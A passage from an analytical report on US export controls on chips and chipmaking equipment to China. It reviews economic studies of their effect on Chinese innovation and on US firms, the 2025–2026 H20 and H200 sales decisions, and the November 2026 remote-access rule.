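*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that controls speed up innovation. It examines the China Military Catch-All Rule, which BIS issued in June 2007. The rule required American exporters to get a licence for certain dual-use (civilian and military) goods if they knew or should have known that the goods were for military use in China. Many exporters couldn't work out their customers' ties to the Chinese military, so they avoided any sale that looked risky.

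A 2006 draft of the rule covered 77 product codes in the international customs classification. After public comments, BIS dropped 18 and controlled the other 59. The largest group of controlled goods was electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors. The dropped goods made a natural comparison group because BIS had thought them sensitive enough to include in the draft but did not control them in the final rule.

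Liu and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in a group affected by a policy with changes in a similar, unaffected group. They classified a Chinese firm as affected if it had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007, and as a comparison firm if it had imported some of the 18 dropped products but none of the controlled ones.

effect = (affected firms after − affected firms before) − (comparison firms after − comparison firms before)

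Suppose affected firms went from 10 patents a year to 18, while comparison firms went from 10 to 13. The estimated effect is 8 − 3, or 5 patents a year.

The regression makes this comparison for about 10,000 firms between 2000 and 2013. It measures each firm against its own past, so a firm that always patented heavily does not distort the result. It also adjusts for anything that affected all firms in the same county in the same year, such as a generous local government, and for the fact that firms already growing fast or doing a lot of research before 2007 might have developed differently anyway.

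| Outcome | Change relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on applications | +30.4% |

Other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost American goods. Affected firms began to do more research soon after the rule and were still doing so six years later. Private firms account for the increase, but the sample of state-owned firms was too small to give a clear answer. Affected firms also shrank slightly relative to the comparison firms, with sales down 3.4% and capital down 5.7%.

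Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded more narrowly. Their patent applications related to those goods rose by 361%, but their other applications did not rise significantly. The percentage is so large partly because these firms had hardly patented in the area before. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm per year, from an implied base of about 0.02. Across the 1,321 affected suppliers, that means a rise from roughly 26 related applications a year to almost 120.

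### Weak points in the 2007 study

BIS chose which 18 products to drop based on how useful each was to the military, how much of it the United States exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. Importers of the dropped goods may therefore have differed from importers of the controlled goods in ways that affected their later research. To address this, Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a comparison firm of similar size, industry and research history. The increase in patents remained, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. Several of the patent results also lost significance under another method, which needed complete records for every firm and so used a much smaller sample.

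The percentages are less exact than they look, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Applications for all patents rose by 41.3%, which is less than the increase in either of the two groups that make up the total. This would be impossible with plain counts. It can happen here because Liu and colleagues transformed each count with a function that works like a logarithm but can handle zeros, then converted the results back into percentages.

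The supplier result could overstate how inventive the average supplier was. The tax records that show which Chinese firms sold to which begin only in 2014, seven years after the rule, and Liu and colleagues assumed that the 2014 suppliers had been suppliers all along. But a company that developed a good substitute in 2009 and won customers with it would also appear in the 2014 records, while one that tried and failed might not.

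Even so, the whole pattern is hard to explain as an error. The number of patent applications that Chinese examiners later approved also rose, which makes it less likely that firms were simply filing copies of foreign inventions.

### What happened to firms on the Entity List

Most other studies look at the Entity List, which applies to named organisations. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), reaches roughly the opposite conclusion to the 2007 study. It matches Chinese firms added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patenting histories. After listing, a firm's patent applications fell by 9.9% relative to its match, or by 14.0% when each patent is weighted by how often later patents cited it, a common measure of quality.

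The entire decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, and on some measures firms without American partners patented more. The top tenth of innovators in each industry also had smaller declines. Cao and colleagues found that listed firms worked with fewer American inventors afterwards, and they infer that listing hurts innovation mainly by cutting firms off from American collaborators. Patenting rose slightly among firms in fields whose technology the sanctioned fields had relied on, which resembles the response of suppliers to the 2007 rule.

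Several studies find that listed firms innovate more:

- Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found more patent applications and more R&D relative to revenue among companies on China's stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022.
- Anwar, Hu and colleagues, in *Export controls and innovation performance*, also found gains, and examined government grants as one of the reasons.
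- *Research on US high-tech export controls and innovation performance of China's enterprises* found better and more efficient innovation, but its sample had only 33 listed firms.

Listing also appears to make firms much smaller. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 and found that listing reduced revenue by an average of 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. The reduction in revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth. The paper found no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, a sign of whether a firm can pay its debts.

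The solvency result is weak because the sample includes only firms that published accounts for at least three years after being added to the list, so a firm that went bankrupt in the second year would be missing. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese names on the list (about 12%) had enough data. Albertson and colleagues also could not see whether a listed firm moved part of its business to a new company with a different name. If many did, some of the lost revenue and staff still exist elsewhere.

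These losses can make R&D appear to grow when it hasn't. If a firm spends 10 million yuan on R&D and its revenue falls by 58% from 100 million yuan, its ratio of R&D to revenue rises from 10% to 24% with no change in spending. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, therefore measured the amount spent, using data from 2015 to 2022. They found that listed firms' assets fell but their R&D spending did not change significantly. They think earlier reports of rising R&D relative to assets may reflect the fall in assets. This objection does not apply to the studies that counted patents.

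An average across firms can also hide what happened at Huawei, the firm that matters most. Its R&D spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the year before it was added to the US Entity List, to 161.5 billion in 2022. Spending was already rising quickly before 2019, so the listing may have had little to do with the increase.

### What the controls cost American companies

Export controls could eventually reduce the American lead they are supposed to protect if they shrink the companies that make the best technology. In the Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American companies whose Chinese customers were added to a US control list. The suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% more than market movements would explain, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and $130 billion in total.

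The suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment fell too, and banks lent them less. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would resell to listed ones. Three years later they had not found replacement buyers at home or in friendly countries. The listed Chinese firms found new suppliers in China and bought more from existing suppliers in third countries.

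The $130 billion is investors' estimate of lost future profits, made within days of each announcement, and it could be wrong. But other evidence also points to real costs. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026) uses US customs records to study 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia. American firms that sold the restricted goods also exported less of their other products and less to other countries, and they cut their average payroll.

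None of this shows that American chip companies do less research. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, used investor calls to sort the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks by whether the controls affected them. In the two years after October 2022, affected companies spent 68% more on R&D than in the two years before, while the others spent 27% more.

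The controls almost certainly did not cause that difference. The companies that sell the chips and machines Washington restricts also profit most from the AI boom, as CSIS acknowledges. Still, the controls were not damaging enough to stop these companies from spending much more on research, though they might have spent even more if they had kept their Chinese sales. CSIS also chose its companies from the index as it stood in September 2024, which favours firms that had done well. Anwar and colleagues looked at American suppliers in general and found that the suppliers' innovation fell.

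Another CSIS article, *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?*, argues that export controls should be judged by how American firms stand relative to their competitors, rather than by lost sales. In this view, a lost sale does little harm unless a foreign rival makes it instead. In *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, Lam and Santacreu (2025) model a similar trade-off. If the United States cares only about consumption, it has no reason to impose export controls in their model. If it also values being ahead of China, controls can be worth their cost, but a complete ban goes too far once China is likely to retaliate.

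### Whether other countries filled the gap

Under US export controls, foreign rivals often sold chipmaking equipment instead of US firms. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a paper from the European Commission's research centre, examines four rounds of US controls between 2020 and 2023. It uses monthly data on exports of 32 types of chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment from the United States and six other economies.

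Their method adds another comparison to difference-in-differences. They measured how exports of controlled products to China changed relative to exports of the same products to other countries, and relative to exports of uncontrolled products to China. This removes the effect of a worldwide shortage of a product or a general slump in Chinese demand.

American chip exports to China fell by about 21%, but equipment exports did not change significantly. Equipment exports to China from the other economies rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European Union, 94% for Singapore and 65% for Japan. Taiwan was the exception, as its equipment exports fell by 37.7% and its chip exports by 25.8%.

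The controls probably caused only part of the increase. China was already subsidising new chip factories, which may have needed the same types of equipment that Washington restricted. When Bonnet and colleagues adjusted more strictly for Chinese demand for broad groups of products, the estimated increase fell from 66% to about 37%, which was still clearly positive. Some of the increase was also stockpiling. Chinese buyers expected the Netherlands and Japan to introduce their own controls, as both did in 2023, and bought machines while they could. Such purchases bring forward imports from later years, so they can't continue indefinitely.

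The chip figures are a poor guide to AI chips. The customs categories combine many kinds of chip, and TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so a processor shipped from there to China never appears in American export data. Taiwan's fall of 25.8% may reflect the AI chip rules better than the American figure does.

### How the results could all be true

| Study | Rule | Period | What happened to the affected firms |
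|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on certain goods | 2000–2013 | More R&D and patents, slightly lower sales |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Firms listed 2013–2019 | Fewer patents, of lower quality |
| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List | 2017–2022 | More patents and R&D |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | 2015–2022 | No clear change in R&D, fewer assets |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 2012–2024 | Much lower revenue, employment and assets |

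The 2007 rule restricted firms less than a listing does. It made some goods hard to buy, which gave firms a reason to invent substitutes, but they could still buy other American products and work with American engineers. A listed firm has a stronger reason to innovate, but it loses access to most American technology and, as Cao and colleagues found, to many of its American research partners. This may be why listed firms' patents fell only where there had been American partners.

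Some of the remaining differences between findings may come from how long each study followed firms. In *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, Yu, Wang and Zhang studied companies on China's stock exchanges from 2010 to 2017 and found that controls reduced innovation at first but led firms to do more of their own R&D in the long run. The 2007 study could follow firms for six years, which gave them time to adapt. But time can't explain all of the differences, since Zhang and colleagues found an increase within a few years of listing.

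The US government tends to list large and inventive companies. Before listing, the listed firms in the study by Albertson and colleagues had on average about five times the revenue of other Chinese firms in the same industries. If BIS lists a company because its research is advancing quickly, the company's patents may keep rising afterwards for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues treat listing as an outside event because firms can hardly predict it, but a decision can surprise a firm without being random. Matching listed firms with similar unlisted ones helps only if the firms' accounts and patents reflect what worried BIS.

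Subsidies complicate all of these comparisons. Hayakawa and Yang found that government support increased for firms under the strictest licensing policy. An early version of the New York Fed paper, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, cites research by Han, Jiang and Mei finding that Beijing used subsidies to blunt the controls. Extra research can fairly be counted as an effect of a US control if China funded it in response, but not if China would have funded it anyway under plans that go back to 2014. The studies rarely have the data to separate the two. US subsidies can also distort the comparisons, since Hu, Luan and colleagues found that they had a positive overall effect on innovation at Chinese firms in the same supply chains.

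Finally, export controls can speed up Chinese innovation while holding back Chinese chipmaking. To use invented numbers, suppose Chinese toolmakers are ten years behind the machines that China used to import, and the gap has been constant. If a ban spurs them to make a year and a half of progress each year, they gain half a year annually and need 20 years to catch up. Until then, Chinese factories use worse machines than they would otherwise have bought. A study of patents would detect only the faster innovation, not the harm to chipmaking.

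### What patent counts leave out

Economists use patents to measure innovation because every application has a date, an owner and a subject. But a patent can cover a new idea that no factory can use. To make advanced chips, a company must get thousands of steps right on almost every wafer. Much of the knowledge this takes is in settings and habits that firms keep secret, and a company on an export control list may have additional reasons not to publish.

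Firms also patent for reasons unrelated to capability. Hayakawa and Yang cite research on a patenting boom in China between 2007 and 2011, when makers of computers and telecommunications equipment were especially likely to patent for strategic reasons. The boom began in the same year as the rule that Liu and colleagues studied, and electrical machinery was the largest category of controlled goods. The matched comparison by Liu and colleagues accounts for industry, which should reduce this problem.

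Firms file patents where they want to sell. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American applications for Chinese patents fell by 12% to 40% in the fields that US restrictions covered. American inventors had less reason to protect inventions in a market they could not serve, though they were presumably no less inventive. Chinese firms also filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps because the US market had become less promising.

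Results also depend on which patents researchers count. They often count patent families, groups of applications that protect one invention in several countries, because companies rarely pay for this protection unless the invention is valuable. According to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), the commonly used families capture only 1% of the patents filed in China. Counting families may therefore miss most inventions meant for the Chinese market, which are the ones export controls would be expected to encourage. Counting all Chinese patents includes these inventions but also many worthless ones.

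### Why the effect of the 2022 controls is still unknown

None of these studies measures how the October 2022 controls affected China's ability to make AI chips or the machines that produce them. The data in the 2007 study end in 2013. Cao and colleagues studied firms that BIS had listed by 2019. The data from Albertson and colleagues run to 2024, but they cover the Entity List and companies in 57 industries. The studies by CSIS and by Bonnet and colleagues cover the 2022 controls, but they measure American research spending and international trade.

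The 2007 result may not apply to AI chips, because the earlier rule covered 59 kinds of product, many of them much easier to make than an advanced processor. A mid-sized Chinese firm could reasonably hope to invent a replacement for a controlled electrical component, but companies could spend heavily for a decade trying to replace ASML's best lithography machine and still fail.

Plenty of evidence shows that Chinese companies are trying to develop their own technology. A CSIS article, *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, describes growing factory capacity, wider use of Chinese AI processors and a rising market share for Chinese toolmakers. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* reports a Morgan Stanley analysis of 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's technology exchange between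 2022 and 2026. About one in five worked on a technology for which China depends on other countries. But neither source shows how many such companies would have appeared without the controls.

A better estimate is difficult for several reasons:

- **No comparison group.** The 2022 rules apply to the whole of China, so no Chinese company could go on buying the restricted chips and machines as before.
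- **Few companies.** Progress in advanced chips depends on a handful of organisations, such as SMIC and Huawei. Statistical methods work poorly with so few.
- **Other changes at the same time.** The AI boom, Chinese subsidies, and Dutch and Japanese controls all affected the same companies within about two years.
- **Slow data.** Patent offices publish an application about 18 months after filing. Cao and colleagues count citations for three years after that, so their measure of quality for a patent filed in October 2023 would not be complete until about April 2028.
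- **Unstable rules.** Washington tightened its rules on Nvidia's chips for China in 2025 and loosened them in 2026. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls the administration's approach "seesawing". Chinese firms' decisions in 2026 may reflect what they expect Washington to do next as much as the rules in force.

### Studies that could give an answer

The most promising approach is to repeat the 2007 design with chipmaking equipment. Of the 17 equipment categories that Bonnet and colleagues examined, the October 2022 controls covered five. Researchers could compare Chinese makers of the five controlled types with Chinese makers of the other twelve, before and after the controls. The tax records began too late for the 2007 study, but they would show who supplied whom for eight years before the 2022 rule. Researchers would need access to recent records, though,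 and the customs data that Liu and colleagues used stop in 2016.

Besides patents, such a study should measure how many wafers a machine processes per hour, what share of the chips on a wafer work, and how many machines customers reorder. It would also need data on how much subsidy each company received. BIS chose the five types because China found them hard to make, and Beijing probably subsidises them most for the same reason.

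For AI chips, the worldwide boom is the main complication. One way to deal with it is to compare two differences:

effect = (growth of Chinese AI chip designers − growth of Chinese car chip designers) − (the same difference in a country the controls do not target)

The second part removes the effect of the boom, which also benefits AI chip designers elsewhere, but not the effect of Chinese subsidies that favour AI chips over car chips. Growth in sales would be a misleading measure, because a ban on Nvidia's chips gives Chinese designers customers even if their products don't improve. Independent tests of each new chip's speed and power use would be better. Whether Chinese AI models got worse is a separate question, since their developers can smuggle chips or rent them abroad.

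Company statements could supply some of the missing detail. *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Maggiori, 2026) describes a project that uses language models to read analysts' reports and companies' calls with investors, including those of Chinese firms. The models record whether a firm says a control affected it, and whether it invested more or changed suppliers as a result. Executives have reasons to sound confident in public, so this method would work better for finding out what firms did than for judging whether they succeeded.

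For the Entity List, the best comparison would be between listed firms and firms that were almost listed. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds names by majority vote. Firms it narrowly rejected should resemble those it narrowly voted to list, much as the 18 dropped products resembled the 59 controlled ones. BIS does not appear to publish these votes, so it would have to do the study itself or give outside economists confidential access to the records.

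## Selling and renting Nvidia chips to Chinese companies

If export controls push Chinese companies to develop their own AI chips, selling them American ones might slow that effort. Nvidia made this argument to the US government, which agreed to allow sales of the H20 in 2025 and of the much faster H200 in 2026. The Chinese government limited purchases both times. In November 2026, the US government began to restrict remote access, through which Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in other countries.

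Each of these decisions depended on a forecast of what Chinese companies would do without Nvidia's chips, but there is little public evidence for those forecasts.

### The H20 decisions of 2025

In April 2025 the US government blocked exports of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it reversed that decision in July. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) notes that the government then approved only limited quantities.

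The H20 is a poor choice for training large models because its processing speed is about 15% of an H100's, but its fast memory suits it to running trained models. Officials could therefore reasonably allow the H20 if they are worried about training, or ban it if they are worried about how many AI agents China can run.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that the United States should allow sales because it gains when China depends on American designs. The return of the H20 could have tested his argument. If he was right, Chinese companies would have gone back to Nvidia and ordered fewer chips from Huawei. But Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 later in 2025, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives, so the companies had little time to choose freely.

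### How Washington approved the H200

In late 2025 Trump refused to let China buy chips from Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation. After a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 belongs to the previous generation, Hopper, but IFP calculates that it is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

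BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

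- American customers must have enough supply, and the exports must not delay their orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its remote users, and the application must list any from China, Russia and several other countries.

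The easier review covers only exports that leave from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America for testing before it can send them to China. The US government charges a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States.

BIS said the conditions would protect American supply and keep China's computing capabilities below those of the United States. It estimated that the new policy would bring 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork. It did not estimate how much compute China would gain or how Huawei's sales would change. The law exempts such rules from public notice and comment, so outside experts had no formal chance to submit figures beforehand.

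### China's limits on H200 imports

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. But according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Colette Kress, briefly Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without explaining why that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

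The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal about a third of the 1.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China, since an H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100. Morrison Foerster points out that US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. The chips have therefore already passed the American controls, and only the Chinese government is keeping them out of mainland data centres.

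The reported sales seem too low for the number of chips reportedly in storage. Epoch AI's numbers for the Supermicro smuggling case imply a price of about $18,000 per H100e. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 135,000 H200s, but more than four times as many are reportedly in storage. Nvidia may have sold the rest in earlier quarters or not yet recorded the sales, or the Reuters figure may be too high. The 50% cap also raises the question of whether American customers had received at least 1.2 million H200s, the minimum needed for 600,000 to go to China. BIS could check both points, since exporters have to report their American shipments when they apply for a licence.

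### The argument for selling

Supporters of sales expect Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips to keep depending on them, and they expect the revenue to pay for American research. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes Huang and his allies as warning that tighter controls would only speed up China's path to self-reliance.

The most detailed figures on research money come from ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, modelled what would happen if American chip companies lost all their sales in China. Chinese customers bought $151.3 billion of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied 50.7% of them:

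lost revenue = $151.3 billion × 50.7% = about $77 billion

American chip companies spend 17.7% of their revenue on research and development, so ITIF estimates the research loss this way:

lost research spending = $77 billion × 17.7% = about $14 billion

That is about a quarter of the $56.2 billion the industry spent on research in 2024. ITIF also estimates that the United States would have over 80,000 fewer chip industry jobs. Of the $77 billion, Chinese companies would gain only about $9 billion in the first year, while South Korean companies would gain $21 billion.

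These numbers are for a complete break in the chip trade, which ITIF presents as hypothetical. They include memory, sensors and the chips in cars and phones, most of which American companies can still sell to China. Blocking only AI chips would have a much smaller effect. If Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China every quarter, its annual sales of them there would be $9.6 billion, and 17.7% of that is $1.7 billion.

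ITIF also assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule, so foreign companies can take over the lost sales. Washington already uses that rule to control the AI chips that TSMC makes. A company that loses a customer also does not necessarily cut its research in proportion. CSIS found that American chip companies spent much more on research after the 2022 controls, largely because of the AI boom.

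The claim about dependence is harder to quantify. Chinese developers build their software around Nvidia's chips, and IFP, which opposes large sales, agrees that they train their models overwhelmingly on American hardware. Huawei's software malfunctions more often and is harder to fix. Selling chips could therefore keep developers on Nvidia's software even if Huawei still sold every chip it could make. But Washington would gain leverage only if it were willing to stop the sales again, which Nvidia presumably does not want.

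### The argument against selling

IFP argues that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand in China, so American chips would add to Huawei's output rather than replace it. China lacks the capacity to make advanced processor dies and high-bandwidth memory. In December 2025, IFP forecast that China's output of AI chips in 2026 would be 1–2% of American output. Huawei planned no chip competitive with the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. The H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time.

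IFP then calculated how much of the AI compute made in 2026 each country would obtain. With no legal exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China. The lower figure measures performance with 8-bit numbers, which Hopper and Blackwell chips can both process. The higher figure assumes that American companies can use Blackwell chips to calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is about three times as fast. Chinese companies would gain little from 4-bit calculation, because neither Huawei's chips nor the H200 supports it.

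IFP estimated how exports would change the ratio by calculating how much compute Chinese buyers could get for their money. For training with 8-bit numbers, the H200 offers about 70% as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, so a Chinese company could match an American training cluster by spending roughly 50% more. IFP also assumed that Beijing would provide up to $15 billion in subsidies. If the United States set no limit on H200 exports, its advantage would fall to between 1.3 and 4.0 times with 8-bit numbers, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times with 4-bit numbers. The paper's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2 instead of 1.3.

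The ratio of 21 to 49 leaves out the main ways China gets foreign chips without a licence for direct sales. It assumes no smuggling, although smugglers probably moved hundreds of thousands of chips in 2025. It also compares chips made in one year, not all the chips each country can use, and describes the best case for a ban. IFP expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers because China had no competing chip and had not restricted them. The companies wanted H200s, but their government kept most of them from buying.

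Forecasts of Chinese production also vary. If the 2.12 million Chinese chips that DIGITIMES expects in 2026 are each about as fast as a 910C, they equal 1.6 million H100e. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, and if the total grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will increase by about 32 million. Chinese chips would make up 5% of that increase, several times the share IFP forecast. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei made roughly 6% of the AI chips shipped in 2025, without adjusting for speed. All three estimates put Chinese production far behind American production, but they differ widely on how soon it could replace imports.

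### How many Chinese chips an import replaces

Much of this dispute turns on one number, the replacement rate. It is the amount of Chinese-made compute that buyers in China do without for each unit of compute they import:

compute added = imported compute × (1 − replacement rate)

Suppose that in one year the United States adds 21 units of compute, and China makes one unit for itself and imports one more from Nvidia. If the imports replace no Chinese chips (a replacement rate of zero), China ends up with two units and the American advantage falls from 21 times to 10.5 times. If the replacement rate is 50%, China has 1.5 units and the advantage is 14 times. If every imported chip replaces a Chinese one, the advantage stays at 21 times and Huawei loses all its sales.

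Nobody appears to have measured the rate at which sales of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies displace sales of Huawei's. The rate is probably low for 2026 alone, because Huawei can sell nearly everything that its supplier SMIC can make. It could be higher over several years. A Chinese company that buys H200s has less reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips. Without those customers, Huawei finds fewer faults and earns less money for its next design.

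If imports replace few Chinese chips, selling gives China more compute and does little to hold Huawei back, which would weaken Nvidia's case and strengthen the case for a ban. A high replacement rate would support Nvidia's case, because a ban would then reduce China's compute only slightly while helping Huawei grow. Anyone who claims that sales both add greatly to China's compute and cripple Huawei has to explain how both can be true, perhaps by separating the effects over the next two years from those over the next ten.

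Chinese officials left 600,000 chips in Hong Kong while their companies were short of compute. They would have little economic reason to do this if they thought imports replaced no domestic chips, so they may expect the replacement rate to be substantial in the long run. But they could also be worried about tampering or a future cut-off, or be holding the imports back as a bargaining tool.

*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, cites Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst in China, who expects a long halt in shipments to speed up Chinese companies' move to domestic chips. Ma says companies that planned to run models on the H200 will have to revise their plans. The article also reports that SMIC's monthly capacity rose by about 10% in a year, to 1.12 million wafers in eight-inch equivalents. That figure covers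 all of SMIC's products, most of them simpler than AI chips, so it is a poor guide to how fast Huawei's supply can grow. IFP cites a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first.

A Chinese company might also buy an H200 in place of a chip it would otherwise have rented or bought from smugglers. The sale would then neither hurt Huawei nor add much compute, though Washington would have a better idea of where the chips were. A study that compared imports only with Huawei's sales would miss this substitution.

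### The shortage of AI chips in 2026

The debate is more complicated because Nvidia couldn't make as many chips as it wanted in 2026. TSMC's newest production lines were full, as CNAS found, and memory was also scarce.

This weakens the claim that sales to China fund research, because Nvidia loses little revenue by turning a Chinese buyer away if another customer would have bought the same chips. It also strengthens IFP's concern that each H200 made for China could mean fewer chips for the United States and its allies, since Hopper and Blackwell chips need much of the same memory, factory capacity and packaging.

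It is uncertain how strong this trade-off is. TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell processors on its four-nanometre process, while the lines CNAS described as full make three-nanometre chips. By late 2026, H200 production may therefore have competed with the newest chips mainly for memory and packaging. BIS requires exporters to certify that they are not delaying American orders, but a customer's place in the queue depends on private contracts and Nvidia's forecasts, so an outsider can't easily tell whether an American order would have arrived sooner without the Chinese sales.

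### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

For years, US export rules applied to selling a chip but not to providing its computing capacity through the cloud. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's note, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion from BIS, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014. Both decisions came before anyone was renting thousands of GPUs to train a language model.

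Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is, so Chinese companies could not simply buy chips through a foreign branch. The Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters of this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Malaysian or Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could buy the same chips and rent them to a Chinese customer. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100 equivalents abroad.

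### The remote access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will provide a significant volume of compute to companies based in China, Macau or any other place under a US arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places also count. BIS reviews applications case by case.

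"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is quite low:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

Huawei's campus at Horinger has more than a hundred times as much computing power. Chinese companies could try to stay below the threshold by renting a few hundred chips in each of many data centres, but they would need more than 1,300 separate data centres to rent 1 million H100e this way. The rule also counts data centres together if their operators link them to share work, and Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether this applies to them.

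The rule also requires an operator that bought chips for local customers to get a licence before providing that much compute to Chinese ones, even if it took no part in the original export. Chip designers in countries subject to the licence requirement also have fewer ways to get their chips made at foreign factories.

Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will use them, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. The licence requirement will affect the data centre plans of all five countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list.

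Two exemptions matter most:

- **American companies:** Exporters don't need a licence to send chips to a company in the five countries if the company or its ultimate parent is based in the United States. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the condition is a monthly report.
- **Recommendation systems:** The limit on remote access does not cover commercial systems that suggest products or videos, such as those of online shops and social media companies. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security.

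The exemption for recommendation systems could be difficult to enforce. The same GPU can recommend videos or train a language model, so someone has to check what a customer is running, which most cloud providers do not normally do.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". Some shipments already on their way have a 30-day grace period. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may revise the rule afterwards.

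The rule deals with chips that suppliers export to overseas data centres. It leaves open whether export controls apply when a Chinese company rents chips located in the United States, since no chips cross a border. Since 2009, BIS has held that a cloud service alone is not an export. According to Wiley, the rule narrows that position but does not entirely overturn it.

### Who wrote the rule

BIS normally writes export control rules, but it announced that officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written this one and told the bureau to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. Rhodium Group calls this a coup by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent against the Commerce Department. The rule came out days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

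BIS's announcement doesn't estimate how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad or how much of it the rule will take away. In the rule, BIS says such compute could help train models for weapons, spying and cyberattacks. That explains why officials worry about remote access, but not why they chose a threshold of 12 million.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

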